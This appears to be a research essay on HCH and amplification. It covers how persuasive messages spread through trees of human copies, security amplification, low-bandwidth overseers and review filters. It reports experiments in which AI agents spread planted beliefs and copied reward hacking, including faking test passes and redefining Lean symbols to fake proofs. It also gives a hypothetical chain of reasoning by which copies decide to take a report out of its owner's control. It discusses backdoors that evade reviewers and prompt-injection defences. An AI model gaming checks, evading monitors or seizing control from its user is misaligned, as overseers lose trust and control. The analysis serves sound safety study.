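A small model shows when such messages stay rare. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each node asks b subquestions. It starts a new message of this kind with probability r, and passes on one that it receives from a given child with probability p. Let q(k) be the chance that the top node of a tree with k levels sends such a message. A node at the bottom hears from nobody, so q(1) = r. After that,

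q(k + 1) = r + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − p·q(k))ᵇ).

Here p·q(k) is the chance that a particular child sends a message and the parent passes it on, and (1 − p·q(k))ᵇ is the chance that this happens with none of the children. The second term therefore covers parents who start nothing themselves but pass on a child's message.

With five subquestions per node, and one node in 10,000 starting a message, the results are as follows.

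| Levels in the tree | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.04% | 0.30% | 68% |

While the messages are rare, each level multiplies their frequency by about b·p and adds a few new ones. They therefore spread up the tree when b·p is above 1, which here means p above 0.2. When p is 0.15, the multiplier is 0.75, so old messages die out and q settles near 0.0004. When p is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.5, and q climbs to about 0.68 in a deep tree. Doubling the parents' willingness to pass on such messages thus makes them about 1,700 times as common at the top of a 30-level tree.

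The number of subquestions matters as much as the parents' judgement. If each node asks ten subquestions and p is still 0.3, the multiplier is 3. Even a ten-level tree then has an 84 per cent chance of sending such a message from the top.

A parent with ten replies might well be choosier than one with five. But if parents had to forward exactly one reply and picked it at random, p would equal the threshold, 1/b. Any message that parents liked slightly better than the average reply would then spread. Parents in HCH have more freedom than this, because they write their own answers and can leave out all the replies.

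Consultants can also notice that something is wrong. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes misbehaviour among AI agents as an epidemic. It separates the accidental first failure, its spread to others, and recovery, in which an agent recognises what it is doing and stops. The first two correspond roughly to r and p, but the model above leaves out recovery. If parents caught a fraction c of the messages they would otherwise pass on, p would fall to p(1 − c). With p at 0.3, they would have to catch more than a third of those messages if each node had five children, and more than two thirds if it had ten.

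The model also treats all messages alike and all parents alike. In reality, a parent who hears the same warning from three children is more likely to believe it, and a message may become more or less persuasive as people reword it. The model doesn't distinguish true messages from false ones either. The designers could tell everyone to ignore unrequested warnings, but then people would also ignore a true warning that the substation is about to fail.

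### Patterns that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner, another writer on HCH, asked what kinds of message would last in a tree whose people each have about two weeks. He calls a set of messages an attractor if it is a small fraction of all possible messages and a person who receives one message from the set produces another from it. One of his examples is very sad text. If reading very sad text reliably makes Hugh write more of it, the sadness can pass from copy to copy even though the words change.

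Questions going down the tree are the simpler case. The first question a copy asks depends only on the question they received, since nobody has replied to them yet. The chain of first questions is therefore one function applied repeatedly, which is the usual setting for attractors in mathematics. The chain can go in circles. For example, a copy with a question about malaria vaccines might ask about malaria drugs, and the next copy might ask about vaccines again. Even if the chain stops, every copy in it may have been very sad.

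Answers going up are harder to analyse because each parent also has their own question and replies from other children. Steiner doubts that any small set of replies would keep reproducing itself regardless of the question, so he also considers "probable attractors", which reproduce themselves with high probability and may last for a limited number of levels. If a pattern has a 10 per cent chance of breaking at every handover, it has a 39 per cent chance of surviving nine handovers and eventually disappears. If the chance of breaking starts at 10 per cent but halves at each handover, the pattern has an 81 per cent chance of surviving any number of levels.

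To last, a pattern has to survive small changes, because people will paraphrase it. If a message drifts a little from the pattern, the next reader's natural reaction has to bring it back. Steiner concludes that a precise sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a terrible attractor, since one wrong flash could break it. The strongest attractors should look like ordinary human nature, only exaggerated. This argument substantially changed Udell's mind about the strange strings of text that had worried him.

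Steiner suggests several things that might last. One is a way of framing a problem, since someone who first sees the substation as a question of blame may keep asking about blame. Others are an apparent solution that seems too important not to share, a joke, and a seductive conspiracy theory. Most of these aren't bad in themselves, but Steiner worries that long-lived patterns will succeed partly because of human weaknesses rather than good reasoning, and so make the answers worse.

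This is especially a problem for someone who wants the tree to challenge their assumptions. Suppose the Hugh at the root knows he may be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a philosophical question, and asks for the arguments most likely to change his mind. The tree may return whichever arguments spread best among copies of Hugh. Steiner therefore thinks HCH's answers to such questions would depend heavily on luck, in particular on Hugh's frame of mind when the designers copied him.

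### From a persuasive message to one with a purpose

Christiano had a related worry, that selection might eventually produce patterns that pursue goals. He feared that these patterns could become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", meaning that they would choose whatever steps led to some outcome and resist correction. Suppose the substation warning has two versions, and one adds, "Tell whoever asked you, and say it can't wait." If people tend to comply, that version travels further. A version that also answers the most common objection travels further still. The result looks like a message written to reach the root, though nobody designed it.

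A warning that includes a request to repeat it is much simpler than a pattern that can plan. A message in a ten-level tree is passed up at most nine times, which seems far too few for planning to evolve from nothing. The danger would be greater if nodes shared a memory or if later trees read old answers, because a pattern could then be passed on many more times. Christiano thought the problem could probably be solved by making whole groups, and not just individuals, more reliable and harder to attack. But he said that he lacked the tools to analyse it and found it "pretty complicated and confusing".

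Researchers have since bred messages of roughly this kind for AI agents. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues instructed one agent in a team of six coding agents to hold and spread some belief. They had a language model rewrite the instruction over successive generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if it ended up advocating the belief in its own memory file.

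Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Three of the six models tested were immune to a message advocating AI supremacy. Spread also fell sharply when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through an intermediary, and a brief warning about self-spreading ideas gave agents almost complete immunity. These results are encouraging for a tree, where a message from the bottom has to get past many intermediaries and the designers can warn Hugh. But a warning about a substation doesn't look like a self-spreading idea, so someone watching for one might still pass it on.

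The experiments also produced something like Steiner's attractors. In one run, the infected agent asked its colleagues about their last "breach", as if they were whales surfacing. An agent that had been writing code for a simple cipher replied that its breach was realising that "code without purpose is just noise", adopting the style as well as the subject. When Papadopoulos and colleagues bred messages about different beliefs, the same themes of consciousness and persistence kept appearing, as did words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". This fits Steiner's prediction that lasting patterns would exaggerate a reader's existing tendencies, though here the readers were language models. The experimenters also did much of the selecting themselves, whereas in HCH parents would have to do it by choosing among replies.

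### The same danger in ordinary research

One reader of Steiner's analysis replied that human researchers also read each other's work and pass on what convinces them. If a reliable imitation of the researchers would end up in a strange attractor, so would the researchers. By the same reasoning, if people can solve the alignment problem, a large enough group of faithful imitations should solve it too.

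Wentworth accepts part of the premise, since he thinks selection among ideas has already significantly crippled civilisation. But Steiner gave three reasons to expect more trouble in HCH. Its members are all copies of one mind. They can pass each other far less information than a person remembers from one day to the next. And they have to produce something that counts as an answer, whereas a researcher can end the day without one.

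The first difference could matter a great deal. Suppose each handover goes to a different person, who decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of passing the message on. The message's chance of getting through nine handovers is 0.3⁹, or about two in 100,000. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of messages would persuade Hugh to pass them on, and that all his copies react as he does. Then 30 per cent of messages get through all nine handovers.

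The reader thought designers could deal with these differences. They could copy a whole community of researchers who talk on a forum, though not the entire world, because hostile AI might get in. They could also define "an answer" as the most useful thoughts from a long series of attempts, with each person studying the previous person's results and trying to improve on them. If two weeks weren't enough to absorb those results, each person could have longer.

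Steiner agreed that there are fairly obvious solutions if the designers have actual imitations of people to work with, but thought the problems would be harder for the trained models that approximate HCH. That seems a reasonable conclusion, but the solutions change the proposal. A community whose members have months to study each other's work is much more like ordinary research than like a tree of people with fifteen minutes each, and the solutions are reassuring largely because of that resemblance.

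Ordinary research also tests ideas with experiments. A participant in the discussion with Wentworth suggested that HCH is particularly vulnerable to persuasive ideas because it so rarely does this. If the person with the substation report could ask an engineer to test the equipment, they would no longer have to judge the warning by how convincing it sounded. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. He also expected copies of himself to resist persuasive nonsense even without experiments, because they would be watching for it, but he wasn't sure. He suspected most people would say the same about their own copies, and that most of them would be wrong.

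### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

No experiment has followed a persuasive message up a deep tree of people. In a related study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most ran on a single model, so they were about as alike as copies of Hugh.

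Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

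Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. A third of team members cheated in the opening round, before the record held any examples, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests was accepted.

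A recommendation from the cheater didn't make other agents more likely to copy the cheat. When the record showed the cheat but not whether it was accepted, 54 of 84 agents copied it, and 53 of 84 did so when the cheater also endorsed it in the team's chat. Agents copied a method that worked, and more of them copied it when they saw a sign of approval. Disapproval only partly stopped the copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

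Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of the other agents who cheated rose to 30 per cent by the fourth round. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Under the spreading model, cheating should grow if each of the six neighbours who see a cheat has more than about a one-in-six chance of copying it. The 44 per cent rate was well above that, although some of these agents had more than one cheating neighbour.

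The habit of cheating mostly didn't outlast the conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This is good news for HCH, where every node starts fresh and knows about earlier work only from what others write.

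No people took part in the study. Vaid compares the results with research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and models trained on human writing may well have picked up the same tendency. But we can't predict from the rates how Hugh would behave, because they differ so much even between AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems, and the agents copied a shortcut that helped with their own work, which is easier to explain than passing on an irrelevant message.

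The experiments are more informative about how to test a candidate for Hugh's job. The model that cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone cheated almost every time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, although the model itself had not changed. Watching a candidate work alone might therefore reveal little about how they would behave after reading ten replies from colleagues they trusted.

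In most of these experiments, researchers planted the first cheat, but one can also arise on its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical problems in Lean, a proof-checking language. One agent discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, without changing its text. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

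In Vaid's experiments, a warning worked much better if it came before approval. After an honest agent had named the fault in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record marked as accepted. Timing would matter even more in HCH, where each node answers once and then stops. If a node in another branch finds that the substation report had a misprint, it can't tell the people who have already passed the warning on.

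## Letting each person read only a few words

Christiano's plan to keep anyone from reading a whole dangerous message depends on strictly limiting what each person may read. An overseer is the person who does the work at a node, and Saunders distinguished two kinds. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a small fixed set, and this limit covers replies as well as the question. Everything else stays behind pointers, which a node can pass on without opening.

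### A lease and a letter

Suppose a landlord asks whether a tenant gave enough notice, and attaches a two-page letter and a 40-clause lease. In a low-bandwidth tree, the work might go like this.

| What the node reads | What it does | What it hasn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tenant give enough notice? Lease: #1. Letter: #2. | Asks how much notice the lease requires, when the tenant wrote and when the tenant is leaving | Both documents |
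| How many days' notice does #1 require? | Asks which clause is about notice, gets back a pointer, #3, and asks how many days #3 requires | The clause and the rest of the lease |
| Which clause of #1 is about notice? | Asks the same question about each clause in turn | All 40 clauses |
| Is 25 at least 30? | Replies no | Why anyone wants to know |

The letter is dated 3 May and the tenant is leaving on 28 May, which is 25 days' notice. The lease requires 30, so the root replies that the notice was five days short.

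Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains pointers with a multiplication problem. A parent asks for 300 × 5,019 but replaces each number with a pointer to a separate message, so the next node reads only "What is #1 * #2?" That node can open #2 and see 5,019, and it can also ask another node whether #1 equals 1 without opening it. Long texts work the same way, so a node that opens a book sees one sentence and a pointer to the rest.

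Suppose that the fourth paragraph of the tenant's letter would turn Hugh against the task if he read it. The node looking for dates asks whether each paragraph contains one, and the nodes below it check a word or two each, so nobody reads the whole paragraph. But if the paragraph said that the landlord had agreed to 20 days' notice, nobody would notice that either unless some node thought to ask whether the letter mentions such an agreement.

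Meta-execution also hides the question. Whenever a node would have to act, the system instead asks a new tree, "What action should we take in context #1?" As Ought describes it, opening #1 might give "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and opening #2 leads to the word's letters. The people in the new tree decide what the node should do, though none of them has read the question it faces. The system also builds the answer in pieces. In Christiano's version, it asks for the first character of the reply, then for the rest, and can go all the way down to yes-or-no questions. Each computation has a budget of, say, a billion operations, and a node that asks a subquestion must give it part of its own budget.

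Builders of AI agents now use pointers for a similar reason. A stranger can plant instructions in an email that an agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection. In one defence, the model that makes the plan never reads the email. A second model, which can't send or delete anything, reads it and stores what it finds under a label, and the planner refers only to the label. The stranger can put a false address behind the label but can't add a step to the plan. This works less well when the right plan depends on what the email says, as the landlord's answer might depend on the fourth paragraph.

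### Making the simplest attack harder to find

In security amplification, a group is "harder to attack" than its members if an attacker would have to search longer to find an input that makes the group misbehave.

Christiano assigns every question a complexity, k. Questions of complexity k⁰ or less are too simple to divide. The simplest attack on a single person has complexity kᴬ. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If so, the group can break any question of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces below kᴬ. Those pieces must be safe, because no attack on a person is that simple. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Designers can then build a group out of such groups, and repeat this until finding an attack is infeasible.

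To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random by some method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or think of something in his own life and ask about it. Half the time, he picks a random question and then a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that all this produces the question Q, then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

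With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

The argument needs subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose that each question produces N subquestions, and that several different questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, would all produce the subquestion Q′. Half the draws go through a parent question. Such a draw picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ one time in N. Adding up the parents gives

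µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because other methods can produce Q′ too. In Christiano's example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquestion with many possible parent questions is more probable, and so simpler.

The subquestion Q′ is certain to be simpler than a particular parent Q if Q contributes at most 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. When N is 16, that share is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so the subquestion has to lose about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Someone who read only the subquestion and guessed that Q was its parent would be right at most one time in 32.

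For example, if a subquestion has 64 equally likely parents, each with a complexity of 40 bits, their combined probability is 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity below 39 bits. With only 16 such parents, the upper bound is 41 bits, so the subquestion could be more complex than its parents. If complexity fell by one bit per level, getting from 100 bits to 27 would take 73 levels. If every subquestion had 1,024 equally likely parents, it would take 15.

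Christiano thinks the real situation is better than the formula implies. The tree could have started from many different questions, which adds possible parents, and some subquestions are simple enough to come up often by other methods.

But discarding information conflicts with the remedy for an earlier failure, in which the node that chose the video player needed to know why anyone wanted more views. A subquestion that explains its purpose makes its parent easier to guess, so it is less likely to be simpler than its parent. A pointer to the purpose avoids this problem only until somebody opens it. The formula also covers only questions passed down the tree. The warning about the substation was a reply passed up, so designers would also have to keep replies short or put them behind pointers.

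Christiano acknowledges that much of this is provisional. He says there is "no way" his definition of complexity is the right one, and that a better one would probably have to guarantee that any small set of subquestions has many possible parents. The argument also assumes that a group of corrigible people is itself corrigible, which he calls an open question. In a later note to an earlier account of the scheme, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. In *Prize for probable problems*, he said that a critic's comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

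### What testers could check, and how many words that is

The claim that simple questions are safe is the easiest to test. A tester who wrote a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 250,000 a year, which Christiano rounds down to 200,000. Ten testers would produce about two million. He suspects that if they made a little effort to look for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by drawing questions at random. A year of their work would then find as many attacks as testing between 20 million and two billion random questions.

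That range includes the 10⁸ random questions that Christiano was comfortable with. It is far below the 10³⁰ that worry him, which would take the same ten people at least 5 × 10²⁰ years. He doesn't know at what point between those two numbers attacks would start to appear. The definition of complexity helps the testers because half the draws are subquestions, so an attack that arises naturally inside a tree counts as fairly simple. With N at 16, each level below an ordinary question adds at most 5 bits.

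Saunders treats Christiano's two figures as sizes for the set of messages that an overseer may read. This is reasonable because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. But passing the test wouldn't quite clear them all, because a question with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37 per cent chance of never coming up in 10⁸ random draws.

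In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. This is roughly how much an overseer could read in each case.

| Kind of message | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 | 21 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of ordinary English | 5 | 18 |

Saunders's own figures are almost the same except in the last row, where he has 10 and 38 words. These imply about 2.6 bits per word of ordinary English, which is too low. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries very roughly one bit per letter for a reader who can use the preceding text, or five to six bits for a word and the space after it. He also estimated 2.62 bits per letter from word frequencies. Saunders may have taken that figure as bits per word, in which case his 10 and 38 should be numbers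 of letters.

Udell illustrated a narrow channel with a 280-character tweet. If ordinary English carries one bit per character, there are about 10⁸⁴ possible tweets of that length, so a tweet is far too long even for the limit Christiano considers unsafe. His safer limit allows about as much text as the question "Is 25 at least 30?"

Almost none of the evidence about short messages comes from channels this narrow. Even the 50-word replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments were about as long as a tweet. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment could read up to 400 characters of quotations, which is fifteen times as many bits as the safer limit allows.

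### Replacing Hugh with a table

An overseer who can receive only 10⁸ different messages faces only 10⁸ situations. Saunders pointed out that designers could show Hugh every message in advance, record his responses, and use the resulting lookup table in his place. If he doesn't always respond to a message in the same way, they can show it to him several times and record how often he gives each response. At fifteen minutes a message, one pass through the set would take 25 million hours, or about 12,500 years of full-time work. A large organisation could do that, but nobody could do it for 10³⁰ messages.

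The table would do exactly what Hugh does, so anyone who doubts that many uses of a table could accomplish some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could, however wise the person in it. Picturing a roomful of thoughtful people makes this easy to forget. Wei Dai thought that Christiano, when he introduced the narrower design, should have warned readers to discard their old intuitions, because nodes with so little of a person's common sense would think in very alien ways.

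A table also has the advantage that designers could search all 10⁸ entries for signs of bad behaviour before building anything. But harmless entries can combine into a harmful program, as Langlois argued when he compared these trees to Turing machines. *Prize for probable problems* includes Saunders's addition to this argument, which is that if each node sees less, the system may be less able to detect malicious input, so securing individual nodes may make the whole system less secure.

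If a table can replace Hugh, his experience helps only through his reactions to a few words at a time. The tree loses the translator's feel for French and a good landlord's sense of when a tenant is being evasive. People therefore have to make their reasoning explicit before the tree can use it. Saunders concluded that it would be inaccurate to say AI learns to reason from humans in this scheme. Humans would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

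He said they would need effective and corrigible ways of dividing tasks into tiny pieces, which requires a clearer definition of "corrigible", and a procedure for doing philosophy. For example, to settle how a rational agent should make decisions, a question on which philosophers disagree, the tree would need an explicit list of candidate theories, criteria for a good one, and an initial view of how likely each is to be right. A high-bandwidth tree could instead summarize a particular decision for a sensible person, who might choose well without any theory, at least if no strange cases came up.

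Saunders had some hope that defining a procedure that would eventually find the right theory might be easier than finding the theory itself. But overall, he became more nervous about Christiano's approach after working through the low-bandwidth version. He also warned against a kind of double counting. People tend to find the approach plausible because they imagine thoughtful humans reading whole documents, and then become more confident because Christiano is optimistic. Yet Christiano was mainly optimistic about the version in which nobody reads whole documents. Christiano gave Saunders $2,000 of the prize money for explaining this.

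### Whether so little can grow into so much

People following a short list of rules can run any program, so a table with 10⁸ entries has ample room for a general-purpose computer, though it may be too small to hold the knowledge of which program to run.

Christiano calls this the question of whether the limited overseer is universal. If it is, large enough groups of such overseers can reach any level of capability, apart from knowledge they must get from outside. Otherwise, adding more overseers stops helping at some level. He argues that some finite set of questions must be enough if people are universal at all, because the set could include everything a person can ask in a lifetime. That set would be far too large to check for attacks. It is unknown whether a set small enough to check would also be enough, and Christiano considers finding one an important problem in its own right. If amplification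 works well, he thinks the set is about equally likely to be one that people understand or a messy one learned from human behaviour.

He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project and became significantly more optimistic that people can make decisions in this abstract way. He also thought that even if the method worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the group more secure.

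One participant in the discussion of Saunders's analysis expected the tasks to be so small that the tree would need enormous structure to compensate. The tree might have to build theories of what is worth doing that people could barely follow, even with long explanations. If so, the scheme would lose much of its appeal, which is that people supply the reasoning and can understand it.

Wei Dai suggested using both kinds of overseer. A tree of people who can read freely would design the table for the other tree. The first tree might avoid disaster because it would do only this job. For instance, a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes might be large enough for the job and still safe, even if one of 10²⁰ nodes would probably encounter an attack. But if an attack did get into the first tree, the table could contain the same attack, and the people who checked the table would be exposed to it.

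### Short messages that add up

Limiting the length of each message achieves little if a node can read many messages. Four messages from a set of 10⁸ can form 10³² different sequences, more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano thinks unsafe. The first message only has to make the reader ask for more, as Udell's commenter said of tweets.

Christiano's definition allows for this, because an attack can be a series of messages. The limit therefore has to cover everything a node has read so far. Ought describes an arrangement that could enforce such a limit. Each copy sees a fixed-size page of notes, takes one action, such as asking a subquestion, and stops. A new copy then continues from the updated notes, with no memory of the previous one's thinking. No copy lasts long enough to become gradually more convinced.

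The notes last, however, and they can carry an argument that no copy has followed from beginning to end. Suppose a tree is writing a report for Ines, and its notes gain one line at a time:

1. Ines wants the report to be accurate.
2. Her last edits added mistakes.
3. So her edits make the report less accurate.
4. So the tree should stop her editing it.

A different copy approves each line after reading only the lines it depends on. The first two lines are true, the third seems a fair generalisation, and the fourth seems to follow. None of the copies has read anything alarming or changed their goals, but together they have decided to take the report out of Ines's hands.

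Christiano considered two ways an argument could convince people when it shouldn't. A single step may be wrong, in which case a more careful group can divide that step further. Here, someone might ask how many edits Ines has made in all and how many were mistakes. Or each step may look right even though the whole argument shouldn't have convinced anyone. The tree can then describe how it reached its conclusion and ask whether that was a good way to reach it. Christiano worried about an argument that would pass this check too, and the check on the check, and so on, because further rounds of security amplification would never expose it. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument which survived so much scrutiny would really be a bad one.

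That point is fair for arguments over facts. It is less reassuring for Ines's report, where the worst thing about the fourth line is that it takes away her control. A copy that reads "Does 4 follow from 1 and 3?" has to know that her control matters, because the question doesn't mention it.

Small doubts can also go unreported. If an argument has 20 steps, and each independently has a 97 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 54 per cent chance of being right, but copies who can reply only yes or no would approve every step. Letting them report probabilities would help, though it would use some of the few bits they have.

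A node can also come up with dangerous words itself. Christiano imagined that Hugh fails whenever he reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a message contains the phrase, the tree can represent the sentence as a claim that somebody lacks a certain property, with the details behind pointers, so that nobody has to read it. An attacker would then have to get some node to write the phrase. Nodes can make this harder by varying their wording at random, and majority votes can handle the rare accidents that remain. None of this would work if the phrase were as common as "one more", but Christiano thinks that in that case Hugh wasn't secure enough to begin with.

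Some judgements can't be divided. Hugh may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain his answer, and an attacker could build an argument that rests on one such reaction. Christiano suggests asking many versions of the question with the details changed, and treating the reaction as evidence rather than as the answer. If a thought experiment makes Hugh feel that some action is extraordinarily important, the tree would record that he felt this and weigh it against everything else.

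### The cost of reading so little

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later told Wei Dai that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning that AI systems built this way would fall behind those built without the restriction. Hubinger preferred to protect people from strange inputs by filtering what reaches them. Wei Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, because he had last heard that Christiano was evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer.

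An earlier example from Wei Dai shows how the restriction could make a task much harder. Suppose the task is to predict some property of a molecule. An ordinary machine-learning model can learn to do this from examples, without any physics. A tree that has to reason explicitly might need to simulate the molecule using quantum mechanics, and learning the steps of that simulation could be much harder than learning to make the prediction. If the people in the tree didn't know quantum mechanics, they would have to invent it first. Christiano replied that the tree needn't do physics and should instead find and use whatever pattern the ordinary model relies on. But he accepted that this may be a pattern nobody can explain, in which case the designers need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

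Competition could also come from very similar systems. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* objected that a scheme meant to keep up with other AI should at least keep up with versions of itself that don't divide tasks into such small pieces. Another comment there suggested that the high-bandwidth version, in which each person reads more, might be the more dangerous invention because it looks safe. Officials trying to win a war or avoid economic defeat might dismiss attacks on the overseer as esoteric and let the people in the tree read whatever they liked.

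Filtering would let Hugh read most messages whole, so the translator could use their French again and somebody would see the fourth paragraph of the tenant's letter. But someone or something has to check each message before Hugh reads it, and if another copy of Hugh does this, a dangerous message has already reached him.

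## Having nodes review one another and follow fixed rules

Another way to protect the tree is to let Hugh read what he likes and check his work afterwards. Udell calls this "thought policing". Extra copies of Hugh read the transcripts of other nodes, which record everything those nodes read, asked and answered. If the reviewers find signs of bad faith, they remove the node's answer from the tree. Udell estimated that this would roughly double the number of nodes, since every working node needs a reviewer.

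The researcher who said the power grid was safe could fool his parent because he wrote the account of his own work. A reviewer with an automatic recording of that work would see that the prover had returned something alarming. Reviewers can also catch honest mistakes. Someone who read the question about YouTube's revenue alongside the plan for a new video player would probably ask where the extra views came from.

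The idea comes from Christiano, who in 2019 proposed that a tree could check itself. Each answer passes through a filter before the parent sees it. One group of nodes looks for the best argument that something went wrong in producing the answer. A second group considers that argument and decides whether the parent should distrust the answer. The filter repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the answer, the parent gets only a symbol meaning there is no usable answer. The reviewers can also ask subquestions, and the replies go through their own filter.

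One person can't review a whole branch. In the ten-level tree with ten subquestions per node, each branch below the root contains 111,111,111 nodes, so reviewing one also takes a large tree. Suppose a tree goes wrong with probability ε, and reviewing it takes a tree k times as large, which goes wrong with probability about kε. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three reviews fail is about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million, that is three in ten billion when k is 10. When k is 1,000, it is three in a million, so the review would fail more often than the work it checks. Even when k is 10, three reviews take 30 times as much work as the answer they check.

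Majority voting suits review because reviewers only have to say whether there is a problem. But the calculation covers only random lapses. For text that corrupts almost every copy who reads it, Christiano hoped that only a small part of a mostly well-meaning tree could work against the user, and that a group of nodes too small for the harmful pattern to take hold in could detect that part. Shah, who summarised the scheme, said he particularly didn't understand this step and wanted a concrete example of how something hostile could run on top of well-meaning people who read only safe messages.

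### Why the police might win

Udell reports that Christiano is optimistic because reviewers look for harmful questions deliberately, while other work produces them only as a by-product. An hour of review should therefore do more to find harmful questions than an hour of unrelated research does to produce them. This should stay true as the tree grows, because a bigger tree can have more reviewers.

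That argument is persuasive about harm that nobody intends and nothing favours, but it is weaker when someone intends the harm or a selection process favours it. A supplier who plants a sentence in a technical report is also aiming for a particular result. And when parents forward the most persuasive of ten replies, the tree selects strongly for persuasive messages, even though no one in it wants that. Christiano himself started from the idea that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ people could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced human beings.

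Looking for trouble also helps only if reviewers recognise it when they see it.

### Knowing what the node knows

Suppose a node submits a computer design with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. The circuits look ordinary, and the reviewers know less about electronics than whoever added the backdoor. The reviewers will approve the design even if they are honest and careful.

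Christiano uses a backdoor like this in *Towards formalizing universality* to explain ascription universality. If the backdoor would work, a universal reviewer would know about it. It is hard to define what it means for a computation to know something, particularly one that can't or won't tell us, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, a program counts as knowing that 113,327 is prime if it outputs 1 when given that number and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime. An attribution is unreasonable if the knowledge comes from the person's interpretation instead of the program. A program that answers yes to every question doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, although yes is the right answer.

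Reviewers can't be more accurate than the node about everything, because anyone can make a lucky guess. So Christiano asks whose beliefs an onlooker would adopt. Let E stand for the onlooker's expectations, E₁ for the reviewer's and E₂ for those attributed to the node. The reviewer dominates the node if, for every bounded quantity X and any suitably simple information Φ about the other two sets of beliefs,

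E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of a working backdoor at 5 per cent, while the node's choices make sense only if it puts the chance at 95 per cent. If you learn both estimates and still say 5 per cent, you trust the reviewer to have accounted for everything the node knows, so for you the reviewer dominates the node. Most people would say something much nearer 95 per cent, which means they don't think this reviewer knows enough. A system is ascription universal if it dominates every computation in this sense while using only somewhat more resources than the computation does.

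The filter depends on this property. Christiano hopes that any process that tries to subvert the tree must, in some sense, know why its plan could work, so a universal reviewer would know too. He wants this to include patterns that no individual designed. The version of the substation warning that ended "say it can't wait" spread because people tend to obey such requests, and a universal reviewer would understand that the warning had reached them for that reason.

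But reviewers can miss deceit when the knowledge behind it lies outside what they review. Hubinger described a system that searches for ways to betray its users and has the results written into a lookup table. Nobody would attribute beliefs to the table, so a reviewer could know everything in it and find no deceit. Christiano agreed that reviewers have to examine the process that produced the table. They can't do that for the supplier's report, because the supplier chose the crucial sentence by a search outside the tree that left no transcript, and no node that read the sentence knew its purpose.

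The definition also relies on the onlooker's judgement. Shah pointed out that it doesn't rule out a reviewer whose arguments are convincing for the wrong reasons, because an onlooker fooled by those arguments would adopt the reviewer's beliefs.

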